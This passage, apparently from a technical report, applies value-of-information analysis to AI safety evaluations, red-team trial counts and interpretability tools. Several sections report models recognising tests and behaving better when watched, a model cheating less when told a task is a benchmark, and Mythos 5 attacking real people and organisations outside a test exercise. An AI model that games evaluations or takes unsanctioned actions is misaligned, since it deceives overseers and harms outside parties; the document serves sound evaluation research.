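Suppose a stricter test flags 60% of dangerous models but only 2% of safe ones. Blackwell's ordering does not rank it against the original. With two states and two possible results, one test ranks above another only if its flag raises the probability of danger at least as much and its clean result lowers it at least as much. The strict test's flag is stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 30 instead of 8, but its clean result is less reassuring. At a 2% prior, the strict test is worth 10.0 and the original 6.2, because false alarms are the main problem when few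 models are dangerous. At 5%, the strict test is worth 28.1 and the original 30.5. The order changes at a prior of about 3.8%, so deciding which test is better requires some view of how likely danger is.

The ordering is more useful when researchers choose what to sample. Blackwell considers a statistician who knows how common two characteristics are and wants to learn whether they occur independently or together at some other known rate. The statistician can sample people with the first characteristic, people without the first, people with the second, or people without the second. Sampling only from the rarest of these four groups is the most informative plan, whatever decision depends on the answer.

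Blackwell's criterion ranks far fewer pairs of tests when there are more than two states. Suppose a model can be harmless, open to misuse or actively deceptive, and a test flags these three kinds 0%, 50% and 100% of the time. By this criterion, that seemingly good test is not more informative than one that flags them 49%, 50% and 52% of the time, because some decision could depend on the slight pattern that only the second test picks up.

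Blackwell's comparison also assumes that people use results correctly. Someone who does can never lose from free information, because they can ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that free information can hurt people who treat overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose the prior probability of danger in the running example is 40%. A clean result lowers it to about 13%, so the company should still withhold the model. If the company then receives a second report based on the same data and counts it as new evidence, it will put the probability at about 3% and deploy. The second report adds no information, so the company should gain nothing from it, but the mistake loses it 26 on average.

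### Why a little information may be worth nothing

A test that is half as informative can be worth less than half as much. In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that the first small amount of information can have a marginal value of zero. Whitmeyer (2024) explains why in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When there are only a few actions to choose from, each is best over a range of beliefs, so information that moves a belief slightly within one of these ranges does not change the choice.

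Suppose the running example's test still flags 10% of safe models but catches fewer dangerous ones. If it flags only 10% of dangerous models, it gives no information. At the 5% prior, each percentage point of detection prevents an expected loss of 0.5, but acting on flags brings an expected loss of 9.5 from false alarms. The company should therefore ignore the test unless it catches more than 19% of dangerous models. The full 30.5 of value comes from raising the detection rate from 19% to 80%, so research that only raises it from 10% to 19% adds nothing to the value of this decision.

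The number of tests can have the same effect. At a 1% prior, the full test is worth nothing because even a flagged model is worth deploying, but two independent tests of the same accuracy are together worth 5.4 because two flags justify withholding the model.

*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) describes some economic consequences of this nonconcavity. People will not buy information in small quantities, their demand for it will jump as its price falls, and they will tend to specialise in producing it. A safety funder who divides a budget among many small studies may get nothing from any of them unless someone combines the results.

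To prove the theorem, Radner and Stiglitz assumed that the number of states and results is finite, that the probabilities of the results change smoothly as information increases from zero, and that the best action changes continuously with information. Chade and Schlee extended the theorem beyond the finite case and showed how it can fail.

The theorem can fail when two actions are tied. At a prior of exactly 1/11, the company in the running example has no preference between them, so any evidence can tip the choice. Each percentage point of detection above 10%, including the first, is then worth about 0.9. The theorem can also fail when a small amount of information means a small chance of a decisive result. Suppose an investigation never flags a safe model as dangerous, and has a 1% chance of finding proof if the model is dangerous. At the 5% prior, the investigation is worth 0.5, and doubling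 the chance of finding proof would double its value.

De Lara and Gossner compare the same two kinds of evidence when it is observed for a very short time. With a steady, noisy signal, the marginal value of the first moment is zero for someone with a clear favourite action and infinite for someone who is undecided. With occasional events, the first moment has a positive marginal value even for someone with a clear favourite, if a single event would change their choice. In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, De Lara and Gilotte give a condition that depends only on the information. If the average change in belief shrinks faster than the amount of information, the marginal value is zero for every decision-maker. Otherwise, the first small amount of information has a positive marginal value for at least one decision.

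Whitmeyer argues that the result depends on how economists measure the amount of information. Even the smallest study has a positive marginal value if the decision-maker can choose the most useful study of that size, but the marginal value is almost always zero if someone else chooses the least useful one. A safety team with a small budget is therefore better off looking for rare but conclusive evidence than collecting weak evidence, if it has the choice.

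### Barrett's formula without a price on lives

All of these calculations put disasters and benefits on one scale. Barrett avoids this by calculating risk reduction per dollar, where risk is the annual probability of a global catastrophe. Research is worth paying for if the research and the safety measures chosen after it together reduce risk more per dollar than the best measure available before the research.

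Let C₁ and R₁ be the cost and risk reduction of the measure that looks best before the research, and C₂ and R₂ those of the measure that looks best afterwards. The most a funder should pay for the research, W, makes the two rates equal: R₁ / C₁ = R₂ / (C₂ + W). Solving for W and averaging over the uncertainty gives Barrett's formula:

W = E[C₁ × R₂ / R₁ − C₂]

Suppose a $100 million measure cuts the annual risk by two in a million, and research finds another at the same price that cuts it by three in a million. At the first measure's rate, the larger cut would have cost 100 × 3/2 = $150 million, so the research was worth $50 million. The calculation leaves out the cost of a catastrophe because it is the same for both measures and cancels out.

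Barrett's example compares two measures. Tracking and deflecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion and reduce only the risk from asteroids that telescopes can easily detect. A year's food for everyone on Earth would cost $1.8 trillion and reduce the harm from asteroids, dark comets and nuclear war. Barrett assigned a wide range of values to each risk and to each measure's effectiveness, then drew 10,000 random combinations.

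| | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war left out |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk reduction per dollar, asteroid tracking | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Average risk reduction per dollar, food stockpile | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Chance that the stockpile is the better buy | 80% | 0.1% |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

The choice of which risks to include reverses the recommendation. A more surprising result is that research is worth $400 million with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the choice. The formula gives zero for any draw in which the same measure is best before and after the research. If Barrett's simulation used the same draw for both, as its description suggests, the remaining draws must average about $400 billion each, which is possible only because the stockpile is so expensive. The $400 million estimate would then depend on only about ten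 of the 10,000 random draws.

Barrett also claims that research can have a positive expected value even when the best option is expected to stay the same, if the research is cheap enough and reduces uncertainty sufficiently. This contradicts the rule that De Lara and Gossner proved. Suppose a $100 million measure cuts the annual risk by either one or three in a million, with equal probability, and is the best buy either way. Before the research, the funder expects a cut of two in a million. The research will reveal the true figure, but the average of the two possible findings is still two in a million, so the research is worth 100 × 2/2 − 100 = 0.

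The derivation is right about this until its last step, which replaces a ratio of averages with an average of ratios, a different quantity. An analyst who sampled the before and after figures separately would find that R₂ / R₁ averages 4/3 and credit the research with $33 million, even though it would not change what anyone does.

The claim is true only if the funder can act differently while still choosing "the same option". A funder who learns that a measure works unusually well may buy more of it. De Lara and Gossner give the example of a customer who is certain to buy insurance but has not decided how much cover to take. News about the risk has a small positive value to this customer because it changes how much cover they buy. Research could also find a cheaper way to carry out the measure, but that improves the measure itself, so it does not count as value of information.

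A more basic limitation of Barrett's approach for decisions about deploying AI is that it counts only reductions in risk. The test in the running example increases risk at the 10% prior, so a funder who used risk reduction per dollar would reject it, even though it is worth 61 to the company.

### Varying the uncertain inputs

The figure of 30.5 is no more reliable than the guesses used to calculate it, so the analyst should find out how far each guess could move before the recommendation changed. If the prior could be anywhere from 1% to 15%, the test's value ranges from 0 to 64. The peak of 64 is at a prior of 1/11, so checking only the two ends, which give 0 and 46.5, would miss it. Iskandar proves that the value of perfect information is always lowest at one of the extreme priors but may be highest in between. A test costing 20 is worthwhile over most of this range but not below 3.7%,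 so the recommendation depends on whether the prior could be that low.

Iskandar distinguishes this range from the value of information to someone who won't settle on one prior. A cautious regulator might judge each plan by its expected value under the worst plausible prior, here 15%. Deploying without a test would then score −65, withholding 0, and deploying only after a clean result 46.5. The test is therefore worth 46.5 to this regulator, even if a company with a 1% prior would be right to ignore it.

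The analyst can find break-even values for the test's accuracy in the same way. At the 5% prior, if the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, a test costing 20 is worth running if it catches at least 59% of dangerous models. If it catches 80% of them, it can flag up to 21% of safe models and still be worth running. Researchers can compare these figures with the evidence they have about a real evaluation.

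The cost of a catastrophe is usually the hardest input to defend. The next table changes only that cost and keeps the 5% prior.

| Cost of a disaster | Best action without a test | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Deploy | 5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | Deploy | 50 | 30.5 |
| 1,900 | Either | 95 | 66.5 |
| 5,000 | Withhold | 95 | 35.5 |
| 10,000 | Withhold | 95 | 0 |

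A worse disaster makes the test more valuable only until the loss reaches 1,900. Beyond that, the company would withhold an untested model, so the test can at most recover the benefits of deployment. At a loss of 10,000, even a clean result leaves too much risk to deploy, so the test is worth nothing.

An analyst can therefore check whether a result depends on an arbitrary catastrophe cost by multiplying the cost by ten and solving the whole problem again, including the choice the company would make without the research. If the value of the research also rises about tenfold, the result depends on that cost. Often this happens because the analyst has kept "deploy" as the default when it no longer makes sense. With a disaster cost of one million, that mistake would value the test at about 40,000. But a company that believed a disaster would cost one million would never deploy an untested model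 with a 5% chance of being dangerous.

A very large value can still be correct if the company ignores harm to other people. Suppose a disaster costs the company 1,000 and society as a whole 10,000. Without a test, the company would deploy, so a test whose result it acts on is worth about 390 to society. An analyst who reports such a figure should say whose costs it includes and whose decision it assumes.

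It also helps to report the range of catastrophe costs for which the study is worthwhile. With a 5% prior and a test that costs 20, the range is about 740 to 6,550. Readers who disagree about the exact cost of a catastrophe may still agree that it falls within this range.

*What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) calculates the largest factor by which information could multiply a decision-maker's expected payoff under any set of non-negative payoffs. For a buyer deciding whether to buy a used car that may be a lemon, a perfect inspection can at most double the expected payoff. The same limit applies to the choice between deploying and withholding a model, provided the analyst first removes the negative payoff, for example by counting 1,000 for withholding a dangerous model and 0 for deploying one. At the 5% prior, perfect information then raises the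 expected payoff from 95 to 145, a factor of about 1.5, and the difference is still 50. The limit holds however bad a disaster would be, but a funder cannot use it to decide how much to pay for a test.

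## Estimating how much a safety evaluation reveals

In the running example, the test is known to flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, but a real company has to estimate both rates. A safety evaluation usually produces a result such as a score or a count of harmful answers, rather than these rates. To use that result in a decision, an analyst first has to estimate how probable it would be if the model were dangerous and how probable it would be if the model were safe.

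### From a result to a decision

The ratio of those two probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*. The analyst multiplies the prior odds of danger by this ratio to get the updated odds. With the invented payoffs, the company should deploy if the updated odds are below 1 to 10. A prior of 20%, for example, means odds of 1 to 4. The running example's clean result, with a ratio of about 0.22, lowers them to about 1 to 18, so the company should deploy.

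The analyst can also work backwards to find how strong the evidence must be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the required likelihood ratio as 1 / (L × O), where L is the loss from deploying a dangerous model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one, and O is the prior odds of danger. In the running example L is 10, so at a 20% prior a clean result must have a ratio of 0.4 or less. At the 5% prior the threshold is 1.9. Because this is above 1, the company would deploy without any test, and only a warning with a ratio above 1.9 should stop it. The test's flag has a ratio of 8, so it is strong enough.

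The company also has to decide in advance which results count as a flag, because otherwise nobody can estimate how often the test would flag a dangerous model. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 after judging that the model's scores on biological risk did not cross the company's next threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold.

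### What a clean result is worth

Many evaluations send a model hundreds of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. Kaur compares two models, one with half the harm rate of the other, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports claim most often.

A model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of requests has a 0.999⁵²⁰ = 59.4% chance of giving none on a test of 520 requests, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench. A model with a harm rate of 0.05% has a 0.9995⁵²⁰ = 77.1% chance. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore 0.594 / 0.771 = 0.77. A company that began with even odds of having either model would lower its probability of having the worse one only from 50% to about 44%.

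Kaur then considers a regulator who starts from even odds and treats a missed danger as 100 times worse than a needless delay. The formula requires a likelihood ratio of 1 / (100 × 1) = 0.01. If the worse model has a harm rate of 1%, each clean trial multiplies the odds by 0.99 / 0.995, and the regulator needs enough trials to bring the product down to 0.01:

n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.99 / 0.995) = −4.60517 / −0.0050378 ≈ 914.1

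The regulator therefore needs 915 clean trials. Rarer harms require far more.

| Harm rate of the worse model | Chance that it passes 520 trials | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a ratio of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.97 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviews has 2,100 items. The regulator needs fewer than that for a harm rate of 1%, but about four times as many for 0.1% and 40 times as many for 0.01%.

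The number of trials required depends on what the analyst treats as acceptable. If the better model never gave a harmful answer, 459 clean trials would be enough at the 1% rate. The comparison is also artificial because it treats a doubling of the harm rate as the whole difference between an acceptable model and a disaster. If harm rises in proportion to the rate, it may be better for the company to estimate the rate itself. After 520 clean trials, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.57%. Whether that is low enough depends on how often people will use the model and how bad each failure would be.

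A failure can be reassuring when a worse model would probably have failed more often. If the worse model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the better one 0.5%, they would average 5.2 and 2.6 harmful answers in 520 trials. Seeing only one is strong evidence for the better model, with a likelihood ratio (worse to better) of about 0.15. If the rates were instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio would be 1.54, and one harmful answer would count against the model. A company that halts a release after any failure may therefore be treating evidence for the better model as evidence for the worse one.

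These calculations assume that the evaluators notice every failure. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its counts of cheating by AI models as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. If a monitor missed half of all failures, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would appear to have a rate of 0.05%. Searches of old records can also miss failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The scan had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

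### Why discrimination matters more than size

A larger test helps only if each trial is more likely to go wrong with a dangerous model than with a safe one. Kaur illustrates this with campaigns in which skilled testers try to make a model misbehave. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 10/90, or 0.11. At the 0.1% harm rate, about 4,400 clean requests would provide the same reassurance. By the same calculation, one clean result from the running example's test provides as much reassurance as about 3,000 clean requests.

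A campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones is much less useful, although it breaks just as many dangerous models. Five failures in a row have a likelihood ratio of 0.13, so they are slightly weaker evidence that a model is safe than one failure of the better campaign. Readers therefore need evaluators to publish how often their attacks succeed against safe models as well as dangerous ones.

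To measure the detection rate, evaluators need a *positive control*, a model they already know is dangerous in the relevant way. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. The false-alarm rate is harder to estimate, because evaluators would need models they know are safe.

Trying a test on a few models known to be dangerous gives only a rough estimate of its detection rate. If a company built ten such models and its test flagged eight, the exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from 44% to 97%. At the 5% prior, a test costing 20 is worth running only if it catches at least 59% of dangerous models, so the company could not yet be confident that the test was worth its cost.

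### Detecting capabilities that keep growing

A developer that releases a series of models, each of which may be more dangerous than the last, needs to know how late a warning might come as well as whether one will come. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this by placing danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in its examples, and ordering tests by the level of danger each can reveal. The developer estimates a model's danger as the highest level that any test has detected. The paper assumes that a test never detects a capability the model lacks, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

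The *test sensitivity*, r(u), is the rate of detection per unit of danger at level u. If the system's true level is y and the developer is watching for a threshold y*, the probability that its tests have missed the crossing is:

P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from y* to y

This probability depends only on the total sensitivity between the threshold and the true level. If the sensitivity is a constant r, the probability is exp(−r × (y − y*)).

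Bova and colleagues compare two testing programmes, one four times as sensitive as the other. In their main example, the danger threshold is 5 and danger rises by one unit per time step. Their results match sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. The stronger programme detects the crossing after an average of 0.5 steps and the weaker one after 1.5, counting only the crossings each detects. If each step is a new model, the developer may release another one or two models before the weaker programme detects the crossing.

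The gap widens if evaluators have not built tests for severe dangers. Suppose sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6. By the time danger reaches 10, the stronger programme has a total sensitivity of 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4 above the threshold, and so a 9% chance of having missed the crossing. The weaker programme has a total of 0.9 and a 41% chance, up from 8% when its tests covered the whole range. Its average delay falls from 1.5 to 1.27 steps because many of the late detections have become misses, which the average excludes.

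The same formula shows that a test's detection rate depends on how far the system is past the threshold. For a system one unit past it, the stronger programme's detection rate is 86% and the weaker one's is 39%. The running example's 80% at that distance would require a sensitivity of about 1.6. With the same sensitivity, the detection rate would be about 15% for a system only a tenth of a unit past the threshold. An evaluator who measures detection on an extremely dangerous control model will therefore overestimate how well the test catches a borderline system.

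The best place to add tests depends on their purpose. Tests just above the threshold detect a crossing earliest. Tests that begin one unit higher may still detect it, but about one step later. Tests below the threshold cannot detect the crossing, but they show whether danger is rising towards it, which gives the developer time to prepare. A programme that tests mainly for current dangers falls further behind as systems improve, and one that tests only for a distant threshold may give little warning. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimated level of danger and tests for more severe dangers.

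They also argue for starting early. A developer that delays must build the same tests in less time and will have fewer past measurements for judging how quickly danger is growing and what the next tests should target.

The delays in these examples illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer sensitivities from the published evaluations of Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI systems. Real dangers also do not lie on one scale, and real tests raise false alarms. To value a testing programme, an analyst would have to add false alarms, the harm done during each step of delay and the actions available after a warning to the model.

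### When testing differs from use

A detection rate measured in a laboratory applies to a product only if the test conditions resemble real use. A model could pass every test and still fail constantly on requests that the tests leave out. To gauge this gap, Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The test requests had a similarity score of about 0.18 when compared with one another and less than 0.06 when compared with the real ones. The tests may still be realistic imitations of deliberate attacks, which are rare in ordinary traffic, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

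The product around the model matters too. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical assistants that a test of the model alone cannot distinguish, because they run on the same model. One answers a question about drug interactions immediately, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies.

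Evaluators also cannot assume that a safeguard will work equally well on every model. In an experiment with 180 transcripts from three leading models, Vishwarupe and colleagues added instructions meant to help users check the answers. The instructions raised one model's score to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's.

In the running example, suppose that half of all dangerous models are dangerous only in settings that the test omits. Those models behave like safe ones during the test, so it flags 10% of them. The overall detection rate falls from 80% to 45%, and the company could not detect the fall from the test results. It can reduce the problem by testing the finished product, with its actual instructions and tools, on the kinds of work that customers will give it.

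### When trials repeat one another

Evaluators often generate hundreds of requests from a few templates. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse a close paraphrase, so the second trial adds little information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average number of trials in a family (the requests made from one template) and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 10 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 requests give about as much information as 274 independent ones. With families of 25, they give about as much as 153. The regulator who needed 915 independent trials would need about 1,740 in families of 10. Kaur calls this correction a rough approximation but is confident about its direction.

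Readers cannot always make the correction from published results. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, for which evaluators sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. On four prompts, the model gave a response that they counted as more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can calculate a failure rate of 1.2% per prompt, but not the rate per response, which determines how often users receive a harmful answer.

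Skilled testers create a similar difficulty. If an expert tries 100 approaches, each based on what happened in the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial, not 100. A second independent trial would need another expert starting afresh.

### When a model suspects a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. It matters to the estimate if the model then behaves differently, for example by avoiding actions that evaluators would penalise or by performing below its real ability.

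How much a safety evaluation reveals depends heavily on whether the AI can distinguish tests from real use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical AI coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developer did not intend. A misaligned assistant writes insecure code in 1% of tasks, and an aligned one never does. After 1,000 tests without insecure code, the chance that the assistant is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could always recognise tests, it could pass every one, and the chance would still be 50%.

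Most developers will be somewhere in between. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a misaligned assistant would recognise every test and behave well. A misaligned assistant then has at least a 10% chance of passing, however many tests of the same kind the developer runs, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result cannot fall below 0.1. If the odds of misalignment start at even, a clean result can bring them no lower than 1 to 10, where the company in the running example would be indifferent between deploying and withholding.

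Models can often recognise tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so evaluators who relied on what the model wrote would usually have missed it.

Anthropic tried to measure whether awareness of being tested affected what its models did. An investigator with tools for examining a model's internal computations reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation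 awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that these figures do not show whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much, which an analyst needs to know to correct a detection rate.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on Fable 5.2, a model that Anthropic also sells, with weaker safeguards, as Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The experiment used a task that tempted the model to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

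A model that cheats 34% of the time has about a 13% chance of not cheating in any of five independent trials. At a cheating rate of 7%, the chance is about 70%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task. peralice picked the most telling change from an earlier post as the added line, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tests. The direction agrees with earlier work at Apollo Research. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when evaluation awareness was removed and decreased when it was added.

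Improved results on a safety evaluation are hard to interpret when models may recognise that they are being tested. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attacked real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause is improved training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations predict good results, so running more tests of the same kind would not show which is right. Evaluators could instead vary the clues that a test is under way, or look for evidence inside the model.

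A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens evidence of good behaviour more than evidence of bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the UK AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think nothing is real.

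The four break-ins that Anthropic investigated support this advice. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. A model that behaves badly whenever it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous if that belief can be wrong.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Monitoring after release may not make up for weaker tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release tests that several properties monitors rely on to catch misbehaving models are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

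### If the detection rate is 40%

Suppose the running example's test caught 80% of dangerous control models, but the company's new model is better at recognising tests, so the true detection rate is 40% while the false-alarm rate is still 10%. At the 5% prior, flags now save 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 20, and false alarms still lose 9.5. The test's value falls from 30.5 to 10.5, so it is no longer worth running if it costs 20.

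At this prior, the test is still better than no test, because without it the company would deploy every model. Mistakenly believing the 80% figure is more dangerous when the company would otherwise have withheld the model. The table compares the value the company expects with the value it gets, before subtracting the test's cost.

| Prior probability of danger | Value the company expects at 80% | Actual value if it wrongly believes 80% | Actual value if it knows the rate is 40% |
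|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.2 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 5% | 30.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 61 | 21 | 21 |
| 20% | 32 | −48 | 0 |

At a 20% prior probability that a model is dangerous, a company would not deploy it untested. If the company trusts the test, it will deploy after a clean result. Its expected gain from safe models is 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72. It believes that 20% of dangerous models pass, so it expects to lose 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40 from them. In fact 60% pass, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 120. Testing therefore raises the chance of a disaster from 0 to 12% and leaves the company 48 worse off on average. A company that knew the true pass rate would not deploy even after a clean result, and would lose only the cost of the test.

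The same thing happens at any prior between about 13% and 31%. Because a flag's likelihood ratio is 4 and not 8, the company also loses a little at priors between about 1.2% and 2.4%, where it withholds flagged models it should have deployed.

A company that is unsure of the detection rate can use its average estimate for a single test. If it thinks 80% and 40% are equally likely, the average is 60%. This is below the 64% needed for a clean result to justify deployment at the 20% prior, so the company should withhold the model whatever the test shows. But it could pay for research to find out which rate is correct. It would have a 50% chance of learning that the rate is 80%, in which case it could use the test to gain 32. The research is therefore worth up to 16, even though it provides no direct evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

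## Estimating how much interpretability adds

A company that doubts its behavioural tests can also look inside the model. It will usually have the test results already, so the useful figure is how much the internal evidence adds to them:

incremental value = value of both sources together − value of behavioural tests alone

The value an interpretability tool adds to an existing test can be very different from its value by itself. Suppose the company in the running example also has a tool that reads the model's internal computations. The tool flags 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the test's. These figures are also invented.

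At the 5% prior, the tool alone would be worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 100 = 20.5. But it adds no value when used with the test, because it never changes what the company should do. If the test is clean, a flag from the tool raises the odds of danger to only about 1 to 14, so the company should still deploy the model. If the test flags the model, a clean result from the tool lowers the odds to only about 1 to 5, so the company should still withhold it.

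The tool adds more when the behavioural test is worse. The next table includes the case from the previous section in which the test's detection rate drops to 40% because some models recognise the test, and assumes that the company knows about the drop.

| Prior probability of danger | Dangerous models the test catches | Value of test alone | Value of tool alone | Value of both | What the tool adds |
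|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 30.5 | 20.5 | 30.5 | 0 |
| 5% | 40% | 10.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 10 |
| 10% | 80% | 61 | 41 | 64.9 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 40% | 21 | 41 | 48.9 | 27.9 |

The tool is equally accurate in all four rows, so a funder can't tell from its accuracy alone how much it would add.

### Three values of an explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies value-of-information analysis to explanations of a model's behaviour and defines three values. R(I) is the expected payoff of a reasoner who has information I and uses it perfectly.

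The *theoretical value*, R(everything available) − R(prior only), is the most that anyone could gain from studying the case at hand. In one example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, an unnecessary one 0, and no biopsy 0.5. The information about the patient is worth about 0.12 to an ideal reasoner, roughly a quarter of the payoff without it. The theoretical value is the same for every method of explanation, so if it is close to zero, no explanation can be expected to help much with the decision.

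The *human-complementary value* is R(everything available) − R(people's own decisions). To measure it, Guo and colleagues first record what people decide without the explanation, then calculate how well an ideal reasoner could do by seeing only those decisions. The difference is the value of the information people have not yet used.

The *behavioural value* of an explanation is its measured effect on real decisions, calculated as the average payoff of people who see it minus that of people who don't.

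Guo and colleagues applied these measures to an earlier study in which people judged, with an AI's help, whether hotel reviews were genuine. People's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points when the words that mattered most to the AI's verdict were highlighted and by 7 when random words were highlighted, with overlapping margins of error. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the explanation's content, such as closer reading. A trial of an interpretability tool needs a placebo similar to the random highlighting. In a second study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Their own judgments already contained most of what the explanations could offer, and no explanation changed accuracy by more than about two points.

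Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the model's inputs and its prediction. The explanation method uses only those two things, so the reasoner could work out the explanation unaided. In Blackwell's ordering of experiments, the explanation is at most as informative as the inputs and prediction together.

People can still benefit from an explanation, because they have limited time and understanding. Someone who would misread the raw data may find a summary easier to use. Someone who reads the data correctly but often chooses badly may use the explanation to check whether to trust the AI's prediction. But a person who has no idea how the explanation relates to the truth gains nothing unless the explanation gives the answer outright. For example, a release committee gains nothing from learning that a "deception" pattern was active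 in a model if nobody knows how often the pattern is active in safe models.

The proof assumes that the reasoner knows which model made the prediction, but in a safety audit the nature of the model is uncertain. An outside evaluator who sees only prompts and answers cannot work out the model's internal activity, so even an ideal reasoner could learn something new from a report on that activity. The developer has the model's weights. An ideal reasoner could use them to calculate how the model would respond to any input, but no real person can, which is why interpretability is useful to the developer.

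### The toxic-comment experiment

To test the framework on an alignment audit, Guo and colleagues trained two language models on online comments, one with toxic comments included and one without. A judge then had to decide whether a model had learned from toxic comments. The judge saw a prompt, the text the model produced and, in some conditions, an explanation of the model's internal activity.

The explanations came from a *sparse autoencoder*. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild those numbers by combining a few patterns, called features, from a large set (here, 8,192). Another language model, Qwen3-14B, was given texts in which each feature was highly active and described what they had in common. Qwen3-14B also stood in for the human judges and was shown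 descriptions of the one to five most important features.

The theoretical value levelled off at three features. An ideal reasoner who saw only those three descriptions could have obtained about 96% of the value of the full information. The actual judge's accuracy rose by 0.00 with one or two features, 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.05).

The judge therefore used only a small part of what the explanations contained. For this task, teaching judges to use the explanations would probably help more than producing better ones. A funder who measured only the information in the explanations would have greatly overestimated their effect on decisions.

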